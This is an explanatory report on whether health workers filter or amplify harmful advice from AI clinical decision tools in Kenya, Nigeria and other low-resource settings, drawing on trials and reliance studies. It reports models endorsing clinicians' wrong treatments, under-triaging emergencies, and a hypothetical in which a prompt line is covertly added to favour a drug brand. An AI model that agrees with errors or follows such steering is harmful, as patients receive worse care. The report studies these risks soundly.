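# Human intermediaries as a safeguard against harmful AI health advice in low-resource health systems

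## What does it mean to put a health worker between the AI and the patient?

Artificial intelligence (AI) now gives medical advice in countries with few doctors, and much of that advice reaches patients through an intermediary, a person who receives it and decides what to tell or give the patient. The intermediary can be a community health worker, a clinical officer, a pharmacist or, sometimes, the owner of a drug shop. People who build and study these systems often treat the intermediary as the protection against bad advice. Researchers have only recently begun to check, in working clinics, whether intermediaries stop harmful recommendations, pass them on or make them more persuasive.

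A health worker placed between the AI and the patient has to recognise when the AI is wrong. In Nairobi in 2024, a clinical officer, a clinician with a diploma rather than a medical degree, clicked a button marked "AI Consult" for a patient whose notes gave a blood oxygen saturation of 95%. The software flagged the reading as abnormal. But Nairobi lies about 1,800 metres above sea level, where the air is thinner and a healthy person can easily have a reading of 95%. Acting on the warning could have meant needless tests or a referral, but to ignore it the clinical officer had to know it was wrong. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) lists the case among the errors that Kenyan doctors found when they reviewed 1,469 such consultations.

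### The setting and the software

*Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care* (Brey, Gitau and colleagues, 2026) describes three problems in low-resource health systems that worsen one another: too few staff and supplies, poor quality of care, and records that rarely help the clinician who fills them in. It puts the worldwide shortfall of health workers at roughly 10 million by 2030. Doctors are especially scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), the report of a later trial in the same Nairobi clinics. *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2025) notes that only a small proportion of primary care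 patients in Nigeria see a doctor. Access to care is not enough either, since 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system.

The AI in these projects is usually a large language model (LLM), a system like the one behind ChatGPT that is trained on large amounts of text and produces written or spoken answers. When an LLM advises a health worker on diagnosis, tests, treatment or referral, it serves as decision support, a term that also covers much older and simpler software. For example, Rwanda's community health workers use a phone app that follows a fixed decision tree. Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025) warn in *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* that the tree may deal badly with unusual symptoms and with conditions outside its scope. An LLM accepts ordinary notes or speech,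 so it can respond to cases that nobody wrote a rule for.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) print the full standing instructions, or prompt, for a system they tested in two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The worker first writes a note with the patient's complaint, the examination findings, a diagnosis and a plan. Software then attaches the note to the prompt, which tells the model to act as a supervising doctor, lists the few tests the clinic can run, rules out imaging and restricts malaria drugs to patients with a positive test. In one example, the worker had planned to give naproxen, a painkiller, for a joint problem in the leg. The model pointed out a blood pressure of 163/107, recommended measuring it again and warned that naproxen can raise blood pressure. The worker could then change the plan or keep it.

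In this design, the model receives only the worker's note, so it has no information about symptoms the worker does not ask about or does not write down. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) quotes a clinician in Nairobi who said the tool works well "provided that a thorough patient history is taken". The worker therefore affects the advice both by supplying the information and by deciding what to do with the model's answer.

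### Who the intermediaries are

Community health workers have the least training of anyone in the formal system. They live in or near the communities they serve, give basic care and advice, often in people's homes, and refer patients they cannot treat. Their supervisors are usually at a health centre that may be far away. Many are volunteers or, like those in India, called ASHAs, receive small payments for particular tasks. In Rwanda, community health workers complete a national course and then follow set procedures for a limited number of common conditions, mostly infectious diseases and those affecting mothers and children.

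Nigeria's community health extension workers have much more schooling, with a three-year licensed diploma. They are supposed to work under a nurse or doctor, but in a rural health post the extension worker may be the main provider, with no senior colleague in the building. The Kano study shows how far this can stretch their training. The workers there said that outside the study they would have referred 77% of the patients to a doctor.

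Clinical officers also train for three years in Kenya, but the law gives them much wider powers. They diagnose and prescribe on their own authority and often have nobody senior to consult. Extension workers and clinical officers generally receive a salary, which weakens but does not remove the link between what they prescribe and what they earn.

A pharmacist is qualified and licensed to dispense prescription medicines and knows more about drugs than most other intermediaries, but usually has not examined the customer and may depend on sales. An untrained drug seller has the same commercial interest without the qualification. The law commonly limits untrained sellers' shops to simple medicines, but enforcement is often weak. Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025), in the talk *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, note that informal care frequently leaves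 no documentation at all. Without records, an LLM would have little information to work from, and nobody could later reconstruct what it had advised.

A health worker's legal powers also affect what harm bad advice can do. A clinical officer who accepts a wrong drug recommendation can prescribe the drug within minutes. A community health worker may not stock it, and her most dangerous mistake is more likely to be keeping at home a child who should have gone to hospital.

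### Three ways to arrange the advice

In worker-facing use, the AI advises the health worker, and the patient does not see its output. The Nairobi and Kano systems both work this way. The worker does not always need a computer. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025) describes a free telephone line that lets 100 extension workers question an LLM from a basic mobile phone. PATH planned for about 3,000 patient encounters and added a second human check. Medical experts read the transcripts the same day and ring the worker if they find unsafe advice, and the worker must then contact the patient.

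In direct use, a patient or relative asks the AI and acts on its answer without a health worker involved. OpenAI launched a consumer product of this kind, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports on 960 responses to written cases. In 52% of the cases that were true emergencies, the product recommended too little urgency. It recommended that patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, be assessed within 24 to 48 hours, although it handled strokes and severe allergic reactions correctly. Because the test used written cases, it did not measure what families would do after reading the advice.

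An expert can also review a patient-facing chatbot's answers before or soon after they reach the patient. People call both this arrangement and worker-facing use "human in the loop", but the two humans are in very different positions. A nurse at the bedside can take a pulse, while a reviewer with a queue of chat transcripts has only the text, so even one who is a far better clinician may miss whatever the patient left out.

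Funding for AI health tools and use of them are growing quickly. Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has more than 100 clinical officers and its own tool, AI Consult (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025). Within eight months of the tool's introduction in 2024, its use rose from 4% of visits to 47%. In the later trial, the model cost about four US cents per patient. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000*, a $50 million programme with the Gates Foundation that starts in Rwanda, aims to reach 1,000 primary care clinics and their surrounding communities by 2028. In September 2026, the foundation and the telecoms company MTN announced a $25 million AI maternal health platform for Nigeria, with a target of 500,000 women by 2030 (Gioino, 2026, *Gates Foundation and MTN launch AI maternal health platform*).

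However, much of the evidence from live use comes from places that are better staffed and equipped than many where these programmes will run. Penda has laboratories, reliable records and regular training. Staff at the community clinic in Kano can reach a doctor by video or telephone at any hour.

### How the advice can be wrong

Advice is harmful if what it says or omits would leave the patient worse off than correct care would. Reviewers do not always agree on which advice is harmful. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* describes an early check of Penda's tool in which reviewers scored each output from 1 ("actively harmful") to 5 and found no unsafe responses. When Agweyu and colleagues' panel examined the same version of the tool in routine use, it judged that 7.8% of the responses contained a potentially harmful recommendation.

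Some errors are invented details. In one Nairobi record, the model expanded "FGC", the clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", into "female genital circumcision". In others, it added that the patient had no signs of dehydration when the notes did not mention dehydration. An intermediary has a good chance of catching an invention about the patient in the room, especially one as odd as the first. Omissions are harder to catch because there is no false statement to object to. For a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of the abdomen, the model left out a pregnancy test. A pregnancy outside the womb can cause that pain and can kill, but nothing in the advice would have alerted a clinician who had not considered it.

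Advice can also be wrong for the local setting even if it would be right elsewhere. The oxygen warning, for example, applied a lowland standard to a highland city. Clinicians told Obong'o and colleagues that the tool sometimes recommended medicines not available in Kenya, departed from the national protocol on fluids for dehydration, or mistook a local brand of cough syrup for an antibiotic. Local staff are better placed than almost anyone to notice these errors.

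Health workers are badly placed to notice when a model agrees with their own mistakes. If a clinical officer writes down the wrong treatment and the model endorses it, the advice looks like confirmation. This is a common form of harm. When Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the cases their panel had marked as major safety concerns, they found that most were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong test or treatment that was already in the notes.

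Unlike these accidents, steering is the deliberate shaping of AI advice to serve someone other than the patient. It might take only one line in a prompt. The Kano prompt, for example, has a line telling the model to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless there are signs of a severe heart condition. The researchers wrote it as a clinical guideline for a busy acute care clinic, and the naproxen example suggests that the model did not follow it closely. But a drug company with access to the same prompt could add a line favouring its own brand, and the health worker, who sees the reply but not the prompt, would see what looked like an ordinary recommendation.

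### The safeguard claim and the case against it

Obong'o and colleagues conclude from such errors that these tools will need a human in the loop for the foreseeable future. The strongest argument for the intermediary is that a person in the room can examine the patient and check the software's advice. In July 2026 NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* described how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, took a four-month-old boy's fever and stuffy nose for a cold. An alert from the software advised her to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She listened to his chest with a stethoscope and heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. If she had found nothing, she could have dismissed the alert.

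The intermediary also knows which drugs are in stock and whether the family can pay for the bus to the hospital, and she makes the final decision. Clinicians in the Nairobi trial were free to accept, change or disregard the AI's advice. The Kano researchers trained their workers to treat the advice as possibly flawed and adopt only what they agreed with.

A harmful recommendation reaches the patient only if the AI produces it and the worker fails to stop it. Suppose that 8 in 100 recommendations are harmful and the worker stops three quarters of them, so that 2 in 100 reach the patient. This result depends on the three-quarters figure, which is an assumption. That figure is more plausible if the worker and the AI make different mistakes, which is doubtful when the AI works from the worker's own notes.

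There is also good reason to doubt the assumed figure, because the intermediary may know less than the AI. Menon and colleagues cite a comparison in which general practitioners made the correct referral decision in an estimated 73.3% of cases, while five LLMs scored between 79.7% and 92% on questions from community health workers. They expected that community health workers might do worse than the general practitioners. Deferring to the AI is a reasonable policy on average for a worker who knows less than it does, but it lets nearly all of the AI's errors through. A worker who overrules the AI more often, without being able to tell when it is wrong, will reject more good advice than bad.

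Health workers are also short of time. Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour, and the median consultation in the Nairobi trial lasted 11 minutes. Brey and colleagues describe rural nurses who treat more than 70 patients a day, which leaves less than seven minutes for each in an eight-hour shift. A hurried worker can also spoil good advice. In Kano, the model's advice to one worker was to confirm malaria with a positive test before treating, but the worker deleted the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug. The patient did have malaria, so the drug was right by luck, and the researchers did not use these plans to treat anyone.

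Finally, many households trust the person who brings the advice. A mother might ignore a text message from an unknown number but give her child medicine when a neighbour who has weighed the baby every month tells her to. In worker-facing use, the mother does not see the AI's output and has no reason to suspect the advice came from an AI unless the neighbour mentions it.

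## How can one tell whether an intermediary filters bad advice or amplifies it?

A health worker who passes on little bad advice may be good at spotting it, or may ignore most of what the AI recommends. To tell which, one needs both the harmful follow rate and the helpful follow rate. The harmful follow rate is the share of harmful recommendations that the intermediary acts on or passes on, and the helpful follow rate is the same share for helpful recommendations. The intermediary's selectivity is the helpful rate minus the harmful rate. If it is zero, the intermediary does not filter, because good and bad advice are equally likely to get through.

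Two hypothetical health workers, Grace and Daniel, each receive 1,000 recommendations from the same AI, of which 80 are harmful and 920 are helpful. Grace follows 60% of the helpful recommendations and 30% of the harmful ones, while Daniel follows 35% of both. A manager who counted only the harmful recommendations they followed would see little difference, with 24 for Grace and 28 for Daniel. But Grace also follows 552 helpful recommendations, compared with Daniel's 322. Selectivity, the difference between the rates at which a worker follows helpful and harmful advice, is 30 percentage points for Grace and zero for Daniel. Harmful advice makes up 8% of what Daniel follows, the same proportion as in what he receives, but only about 4% of what Grace follows. If Daniel followed only 10% of all recommendations, he would follow 8 harmful ones and appear safer than Grace, though he would be no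 better at telling good advice from bad.

Selectivity can also be negative, meaning that intermediaries follow harmful advice more often than beneficial advice. In Nairobi, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that clinicians acted on 58% of harmful recommendations and 22% of beneficial ones. In Kano, by contrast, Abaluck and colleagues found that workers followed about a third of the advice and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the helpful part.

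Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" for following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) distinguish how much advice a person follows from how well the person chooses which advice to follow. They consider yes-or-no decisions, where rejecting a wrong recommendation automatically gives the right answer. Suppose the AI is right in 7 cases out of 10 and a person follows 7 of its 10 recommendations. Between 40% and 100% of the final decisions could be correct, depending on which seven the person follows. Someone who cannot tell right from wrong advice would average 58%, which is worse than the 70% from following the AI every time. Schoeffer and colleagues show that whenever the AI is right more than half the time, a person who cannot tell when it is wrong will not, on average, improve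 on it. Clinical decisions are less simple, since a worker who rejects one wrong drug may pick another, and a worker who ignores good advice may already have an adequate plan.

Overall scores can rise without any gain in judgement, because if most of the advice is right, people will make more correct decisions just by following more of it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but it found no evidence that the explanations helped participants tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

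### Recording the worker's first plan

If a clinical officer prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic that the AI recommended, her prescription doesn't show whether the AI changed her mind or she already intended to prescribe it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore ask people to decide once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards.

A doctor and an AI can make the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a simulation in which 13 family doctors in Spain interviewed virtual patients by voice. When the AI displayed a wrong diagnosis, the doctors' first choice matched it in 56% of cases, after statistical adjustment. When the software generated suggestions but hid them, the doctors' first choice still matched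 the wrong suggestion in 39% of cases. The 56% figure alone therefore overstates the AI's influence, because the doctors would have made many of those mistakes without it. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant.

Recording a clinician's plan before they see the AI's advice makes it possible to tell what changed for each patient, while hiding the advice from a comparison group gives only an average effect. The Kano study has such a plan for every patient. In Nairobi, clinicians could consult the AI before finishing their notes, and Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what a clinician already had in mind but had not yet written down.

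Laboratory researchers now routinely ask participants for a decision before and after they see the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed did this. They caution that two popular measures, how often people agree with the AI and how often they switch to its answer, do not show whether people were right to do so. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) likewise treats switching as a description of behaviour and appropriate reliance as harder to measure. Splitting the results by whether the AI was right is more informative. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 points after correct feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback. Among students, it fell by 9.6 points after incorrect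 feedback.

Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people in two-step experiments may cling to their first answer, and that in many real workplaces nobody makes an independent decision before seeing the AI's advice. These experiments may therefore underestimate how readily a busy clinician would follow advice that is already on the screen. Of the 22 studies in the review, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, so their methods are more applicable to clinics than their numerical results are.

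### Four cases

Once the first plan is on record, each consultation falls into one of four cases. The counts below come from 109 clinicians who diagnosed skin lesions as melanoma or harmless moles, first alone and later with an AI that explained its answers. *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* (Wies, Hauser and Brinker, 2024) gives the full breakdown.

| | AI advice right | AI advice wrong |
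|---|---|---|
| **First plan right** | Both agree on the right answer. Clinicians kept it in 795 of 853 cases. | The advice may lead the clinician into an error. Clinicians switched to the wrong answer in 64 of 146 cases. |
| **First plan wrong** | The advice may correct the clinician. Clinicians switched to the right answer in 199 of 359 cases. | The advice endorses the clinician's error. Clinicians kept the wrong answer in 131 of 150 cases. |

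When the AI was wrong, the clinicians ended up with 195 wrong diagnoses. The AI added only 64 of these errors, in cases where the clinicians had abandoned a right answer. In the other 131, the clinicians had been wrong from the start and the AI agreed with them, although better advice might have prevented some of these errors. In a clinic, this agreement could still do extra damage if the false reassurance stops a worker from ringing a supervisor or asking the patient to come back.

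Researchers disagree about how to count endorsed errors. Raees and Papangelis explain that the traditional approach counts them as over-reliance on the AI. Schemmer and colleagues leave them out because, when the plan and the advice agree, nobody can observe whether the person relied on the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the same point. Leaving them out is reasonable for studying persuasion, but a health system that did so would miss the pattern behind most of the major safety concerns in Nairobi, so it is better to report them separately.

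Schemmer and colleagues propose two measures for cases of disagreement. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after right advice, which is a helpful follow rate. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that people keep despite wrong advice, and subtracting it from 100% gives a harmful follow rate. For the skin lesions, the helpful rate is 55% and the harmful rate is 44%, a selectivity of about 12 points.

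These measures can also expose a false impression of good judgement. In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked online participants whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Those who received AI advice without explanations kept 72% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, which the researchers took as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. But the same people followed only 30% of the AI's valid corrections, close to the 28% of harmful advice they followed, so like Daniel they were rejecting most advice of either kind.

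### Comparing an intermediary with direct use

Even a selective worker can increase harm if patients trust her much more than they would trust a chatbot. A simple model, which does not come from any published study, makes the trade-off visible:

*Expected harm = patients reached × rate of harmful advice × harmful follow rate × chance that the patient acts on the advice*

The result is the expected number of patients who act on harmful advice. In direct use the third factor drops out.

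Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 patients each receive one recommendation and 80 of the recommendations are harmful. Patients act on 40% of what a chatbot tells them but on 80% of what a health worker tells them. In direct use, 32 patients act on harmful advice. If the worker follows 40% of the harmful recommendations, the number falls to about 26 (80 × 0.4 × 0.8). If she follows 60%, it rises to about 38, even though she stops four harmful recommendations in ten. Because patients are twice as likely to act on her advice, she has to stop half of the harmful recommendations, a harmful follow rate of 50%, just to match direct use.

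The same calculation works for helpful advice, using the helpful follow rate and the 92% of recommendations that are helpful.

| Arrangement (invented numbers, 1,000 patients) | Patients who act on harmful advice | Patients who act on helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| Direct use | 32 | 368 |
| Worker follows 40% of harmful and 60% of helpful advice | 26 | 442 |
| Worker follows 60% of both | 38 | 442 |
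| Worker follows 35% of both | 22 | 258 |

Only the worker who follows 40% of harmful and 60% of helpful advice both reduces harm and increases benefit compared with direct use. A worker with zero selectivity, who follows harmful and helpful advice at the same rate, changes both by the same proportion. Following 60% of all advice raises harm and benefit by a fifth, and following 35% lowers both by 30%. Whether such a worker is better than direct use depends on how serious the harms are compared with the benefits. The model leaves this out, so a missed case of meningitis and a needless vitamin pill count equally in it.

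The number of patients matters too. Suppose the worker who follows 40% of harmful advice reaches 2,000 people, many of whom have no phone and would never have used a chatbot. Each patient's risk is still lower than in direct use, but about 51 patients now act on harmful advice instead of 32. The total exceeds that of direct use once the worker reaches more than 1,250 people. This is not necessarily a reason to reach fewer people, since more patients also act on helpful advice and many of those reached may otherwise get no care at all.

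The model also assumes that the AI gives harmful advice equally often whether a worker or a patient consults it. But a worker may supply a blood pressure reading that a patient could not, or leave out a symptom that the patient would have mentioned. The model also counts endorsed errors as harm from advice, although the worker would have made many of them without the AI. Estimating only the harm the AI adds would require comparing the outcome with the worker's first plan.

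### Who decides which advice was harmful?

Both follow rates depend on which recommendations are judged harmful, and the method of judging can change the answer. The simplest method is to have experts read the notes afterwards. They can cover many cases, but they see only the text, so they may rate a coherent plan for the wrong illness highly. Reviewers also differ in strictness. A single reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37 recommendations that the Nairobi panel classed as major safety concerns.

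A doctor who examines the same patient can notice what the worker missed. In Kano, doctors examined every patient and then rated the worker's two plans without being told which one followed the AI's feedback. Academic doctors also rated both plans for 59 of the patients, using the written records. These patients were selected mainly because the examining doctors' ratings were poor or changed sharply between the plans. The academics found errors in 63% of the first plans, and the error rate fell by 16 percentage points after the AI's feedback. The examining doctors found errors in 93% of the first plans and an improvement of less than 4 percentage points, which could have been chance.

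Abaluck and colleagues think that patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure explain much of the difference. The AI prompted workers to do more for these patients, and the academics valued this more highly than the doctors on site did. The academics had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better, or the doctors on site may have doubted, after talking to the patients, that more aggressive treatment would succeed. A worker who accepted the blood pressure advice could therefore look selective to the academics but not to the doctors on site.

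Laboratory tests showed that the doctors on site made mistakes too. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. About 11% of the blood tests were consistent with anaemia, but the doctors had not ordered a test for most of those patients. If the AI had recommended one, anyone judging its advice against the doctor's plan would have marked good advice as bad. The tests also revealed a weakness in the AI's advice. After reading it, workers added 27 anaemia tests, but only one was positive, a lower rate than from testing everyone with symptoms. However, laboratory tests can be used to judge advice only about the conditions they detect, and a negative result does not prove that ordering the test was a mistake.

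Patient outcomes matter most, but they are the hardest measure to use. Many minor illnesses clear up whatever the treatment, and serious harm may be rare or take months to appear. The Kano researchers could not use outcomes to judge the workers' plans because nobody was treated according to them. In Nairobi, 67 harmful recommendations were at least partly included in the final notes, and the clinics' quality team found no resulting harm to patients. That is reassuring, but a true harm rate of about 4% could also have produced no harm in 67 cases. The team also relied on the clinics' own follow-up records and incident reports, which might not include a patient who got worse and went to a hospital elsewhere.

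## What did trials of earlier phone-based decision tools show about following and overriding advice?

Well before LLMs existed, health workers in many poorer countries took advice from software that followed fixed rules and ran on phones, tablets and sometimes desktop computers. Some trials of these tools enrolled tens of thousands of children and checked on them a week later, so they are good evidence on whether workers act on a machine's advice and whether patients then do better. They are weaker evidence on whether workers filter out bad advice, because the researchers generally assumed the tool was correct and so counted nearly every override as a lapse. Such a trial can be used to estimate something like a helpful follow rate, but not a harmful follow rate.

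### How a fixed decision tree gives advice

Most of the tools for children put an existing guideline, the Integrated Management of Childhood Illness, on a screen. The World Health Organization and UNICEF developed it in the 1990s as a set of paper flowcharts for primary care staff. Many staff skip steps. Bessat, Zonon and D'Acremont (2019), in *Large-scale implementation of electronic Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (eIMCI)*, cite a study from Burkina Faso in which workers checked only 11% of children for the four main danger signs.

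The worker enters the child's age, symptoms and measurements into the software, and each answer determines the next question. At the end, the screen shows one or more classifications, such as pneumonia, with the treatment, the dose and any need for referral. The same entries always lead to the same advice. Under the Burkina Faso rules, for example, a baby under two months with a temperature of 37.5°C or more is classified as severely ill and referred to hospital. WBHM's *Can a digital tablet cut back a country’s overuse of antibiotics?* describes a nurse in Rwanda using a tablet to examine a child with suspected pneumonia. The process takes about 10 minutes, and the tool recommends antibiotics only if the answers point to a bacterial infection.

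Experts can check a tree like this before anyone uses it, because it has a limited number of branches, each written by a person. The Rwandan study and an earlier Tanzanian trial both used a tool called ePOCT+. A group of Tanzanian clinicians, including Ministry of Health representatives, made the final decisions on the content used in Tanzania, and the developers also surveyed 30 local health workers. ePOCT+ comes with a pulse oximeter, which measures blood oxygen, and quick blood tests for anaemia and C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation that helps show whether a child needs antibiotics. Health workers can reject the tool's advice or choose not to use it.

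### Using the tool and following it

Tan, Kavishe and colleagues (2023), in *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care*, randomly assigned 40 Tanzanian health facilities to ePOCT+ or usual care and recorded 44,306 consultations. Where the tool was available, workers completed it in 76% of consultations. In those consultations, they prescribed antibiotics to 23% of children on a first visit, compared with 70% under usual care. A week later, 3.7% of children in the ePOCT+ group and 3.8% in the usual-care group had not improved or had gone into hospital unexpectedly, so most of the antibiotics withheld were probably unnecessary. The prescribing comparison leaves out children for whom workers did not complete the tool. When the researchers assumed that all of those children had received an antibiotic, the difference between the groups fell from 46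 percentage points to 34.

In a follow-up study in Rwanda, *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing*, Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues (2026) introduced ePOCT+ to nurses in 32 health centres, which they divided by geography and not at random. Nurses used the tool in about 70% of consultations, and in those the antibiotic rate was again about 25%. They rejected roughly a quarter of the diagnoses it proposed. They rarely rejected an antibiotic it recommended, but it had not recommended about a quarter of the antibiotics they prescribed. When nurses overrode the tool on antibiotics, they were therefore almost always adding treatment. Kulinkina and colleagues think this happened too often to be explained by unusual cases, and they attribute it to nurses continuing to rely on their own judgement.

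These figures suggest that nurses overrode roughly fewer than one in ten of the tool's recommendations against antibiotics. Out of 100 children, about 25 received an antibiotic, and nurses had added it for about 6 of them, so the tool had recommended no antibiotic for some 80. This estimate treats each antibiotic as one child and relies on what nurses recorded. The override rate was far higher in Cambodia. *Impact of an electronic clinical decision support algorithm (eCDSA) on antibiotic prescribing* reports a randomised trial in 30 health centres with 4,752 feverish patients, in which 45.6% of those for whom the tool did not recommend antibiotics received them anyway. Overall, 56% of patients in the centres with the tool received antibiotics, against 60.5% in the others. The trial did not detect an effect, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large one.

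How often workers use a tool is a poor guide to whether they follow its advice. Beynon, Mhalu and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of introducing pulse oximetry and clinical decision support algorithms*, tested another decision tree in Tanzania, combined with pulse oximeters. Workers used it in about 75% of consultations, nearly the same rate as ePOCT+, but antibiotic prescribing did not fall significantly. Unlike ePOCT+, it did not come with a C-reactive protein test. A nurse with a negative test result may find it easier to send a coughing child home without drugs. The ePOCT+ teams also visited facilities every two or three months and sent them charts comparing their prescribing. Their studies in Tanzania and Rwanda cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the tests and mentoring.

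Burkina Faso shows the same gap on a national scale. According to *Predicting malaria epidemics in Burkina Faso with machine learning*, workers at participating facilities used the tablet in 92% of children's consultations, and antibiotic use fell by around 6 to 15%. Sarrassat, Lewis and colleagues (2021) evaluated the tool as it reached districts in stages, in *An Integrated eDiagnosis Approach (IeDA) versus standard IMCI*. *Realistic Evaluation of the Integrated Electronic Diagnosis Approach (IeDA)* reports that workers' assessment of children improved substantially and correct classification improved somewhat, but correct prescriptions improved little or not at all.

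Bessat and colleagues interviewed 21 of the Burkinabè workers, and about half admitted that they sometimes added an antibiotic to calm a cough, guard against something worse, or spare the family a second visit. Some added one when a feverish child tested negative for malaria and the tool offered no other explanation. Only five of the 21 correctly said that antibiotics do not work against viruses. For a simple cough, the tool recommended home remedies such as an infusion of honey or eucalyptus leaves, but one nurse explained that mothers who had travelled to a health centre expected medicine and would leave unhappy without it.

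Some overrides may have been right. Several workers thought the rule for feverish newborns sent too many to hospital, and the tool had no guidance on burns, wounds or conjunctivitis. But nobody examined the overridden cases to see whether the worker or the tool was right, so it is unclear from these studies whether workers overrode the tool selectively or simply preferred to treat.

### Ways around the tool

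Health workers can most easily avoid a tool's advice by not opening the tool. Horwood, Luthuli and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges of using e-health technologies to support clinical care in rural Africa*, followed 15 newly trained nurses, each in a different South African clinic, who had the child-illness guideline on desktop computers. The nurses praised the software, but three of the clinics used it in fewer than 10% of young children's consultations every month, partly because the trained nurse was not always on duty. Nurses were also locked out after breaks and had to copy the same information into paper records. One said a proper consultation on the computer took 30 to 40 minutes. When the queue grew, nurses went back to paper, where they could skip steps.

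Most of the nurses who did use the software examined the child first and logged in afterwards. A nurse who has already formed her own view is better placed to disagree with the software, but working in this order meant it could not remind her what to look for during the examination, as it was supposed to. If she had not checked for something, she had to call the child back, rely on memory or invent an answer.

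The software made nurses more likely to invent answers because nearly every question was compulsory and "unknown" was not an option. One nurse described guessing a child's age because the grandmother who brought the child had no health card and did not know when the child was born. Others admitted making up answers to get to the next screen.

Direct observation suggests that this problem occurred in Tanzania as well as South Africa. Observers watched 450 consultations in 18 of the Tanzanian trial's facilities for *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm* (Tan, Kavishe and colleagues, 2024). Workers with ePOCT+ assessed an average of 46% of 14 important symptoms and signs, compared with 26% in the facilities without it. But the software did not let them continue until they had entered an answer for nearly all of the signs, so they must have entered many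 answers about things that the observers did not see them check. Workers counted the breathing rate of only 29% of the children who needed it counted, although the rate helps to decide which coughing children need antibiotics.

Some of those answers may have been sensible. The software allowed workers to estimate breathing rate and temperature, and a toddler playing on the floor probably isn't having convulsions. But the software's recommendation looks equally certain whether a worker guessed or measured carefully. The observers saw antibiotics prescribed in 37% of consultations at the ePOCT+ facilities, while workers recorded them in 31% over the same period. The two figures don't cover exactly the same patients, but some workers probably left antibiotics out of the records, which the main trial relied on.

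Entering a false symptom to obtain a particular drug is different from guessing to save time. Suppose a nurse counts a normal breathing rate in a coughing two-year-old but wants to give an antibiotic. She can add the drug by hand, so her disagreement with the tool is visible. Or she can enter a faster rate, and the tool will classify the child as having pneumonia and recommend the antibiotic. A nurse who has used the same decision tree for months will know which answer to change.

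The second route, in which the worker enters symptoms to fit a drug she has already chosen, defeats the human check completely. She is supposed to test the tool's advice against what she sees in the patient, and the guideline is meant to limit her own discretion. Instead, the tool returns her own decision as if it came from the guideline. A supervisor who reads the record will find a sick child, a matching diagnosis and the correct treatment. Any measure of how well she follows the tool will count the case as a success, and the next clinician may rely on a breathing rate that nobody counted.

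It is not known how often health workers enter false answers into decision tools. The Tanzanian observers noted whether workers checked each sign, but not whether the answers they entered were true. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of records. In *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, a physician describes being unable to prescribe until new data was entered and says "you are just going to make it up". *An Exploration of the Unintended Consequences of Performance-Based Financing* found that staff in at least three of six facilities in Burkina Faso consistently falsified their child-illness registers, which counted towards a quality score in a performance-based payment scheme. In one facility, the drug manager filled in the registers at home.

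Workers using ePOCT+ had little need to enter false symptoms, because they could add an antibiotic without anyone's permission. They would have more reason to do so if the tool blocked overrides or a manager punished workers for overriding it. It may be safer to let workers disagree openly and ask them why, especially if their pay depends on what the tool recommends, as it can for drug sellers.

### Where good advice failed after the tool

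Good advice can fail to help the patient even when the worker accepts it. This is especially likely with tools for community health workers, because other people have to complete the treatment. *Causes and circumstances of maternal death* describes the CLIP trials in India, Pakistan and Mozambique, in which community health workers visited pregnant women at home and used an app to look for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. The workers could give a first treatment, but the woman then had to get to a health facility. *A community-based intervention to improve screening, referral and follow-up of non-communicable diseases* describes a similar division of work in SMARThealth, a programme in India. Community health workers called ASHAs screen people with a tablet app, which refers those at high risk to a health centre. A doctor there has a second app that suggests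 medication, but patients benefit only if they make the journey and the doctor acts.

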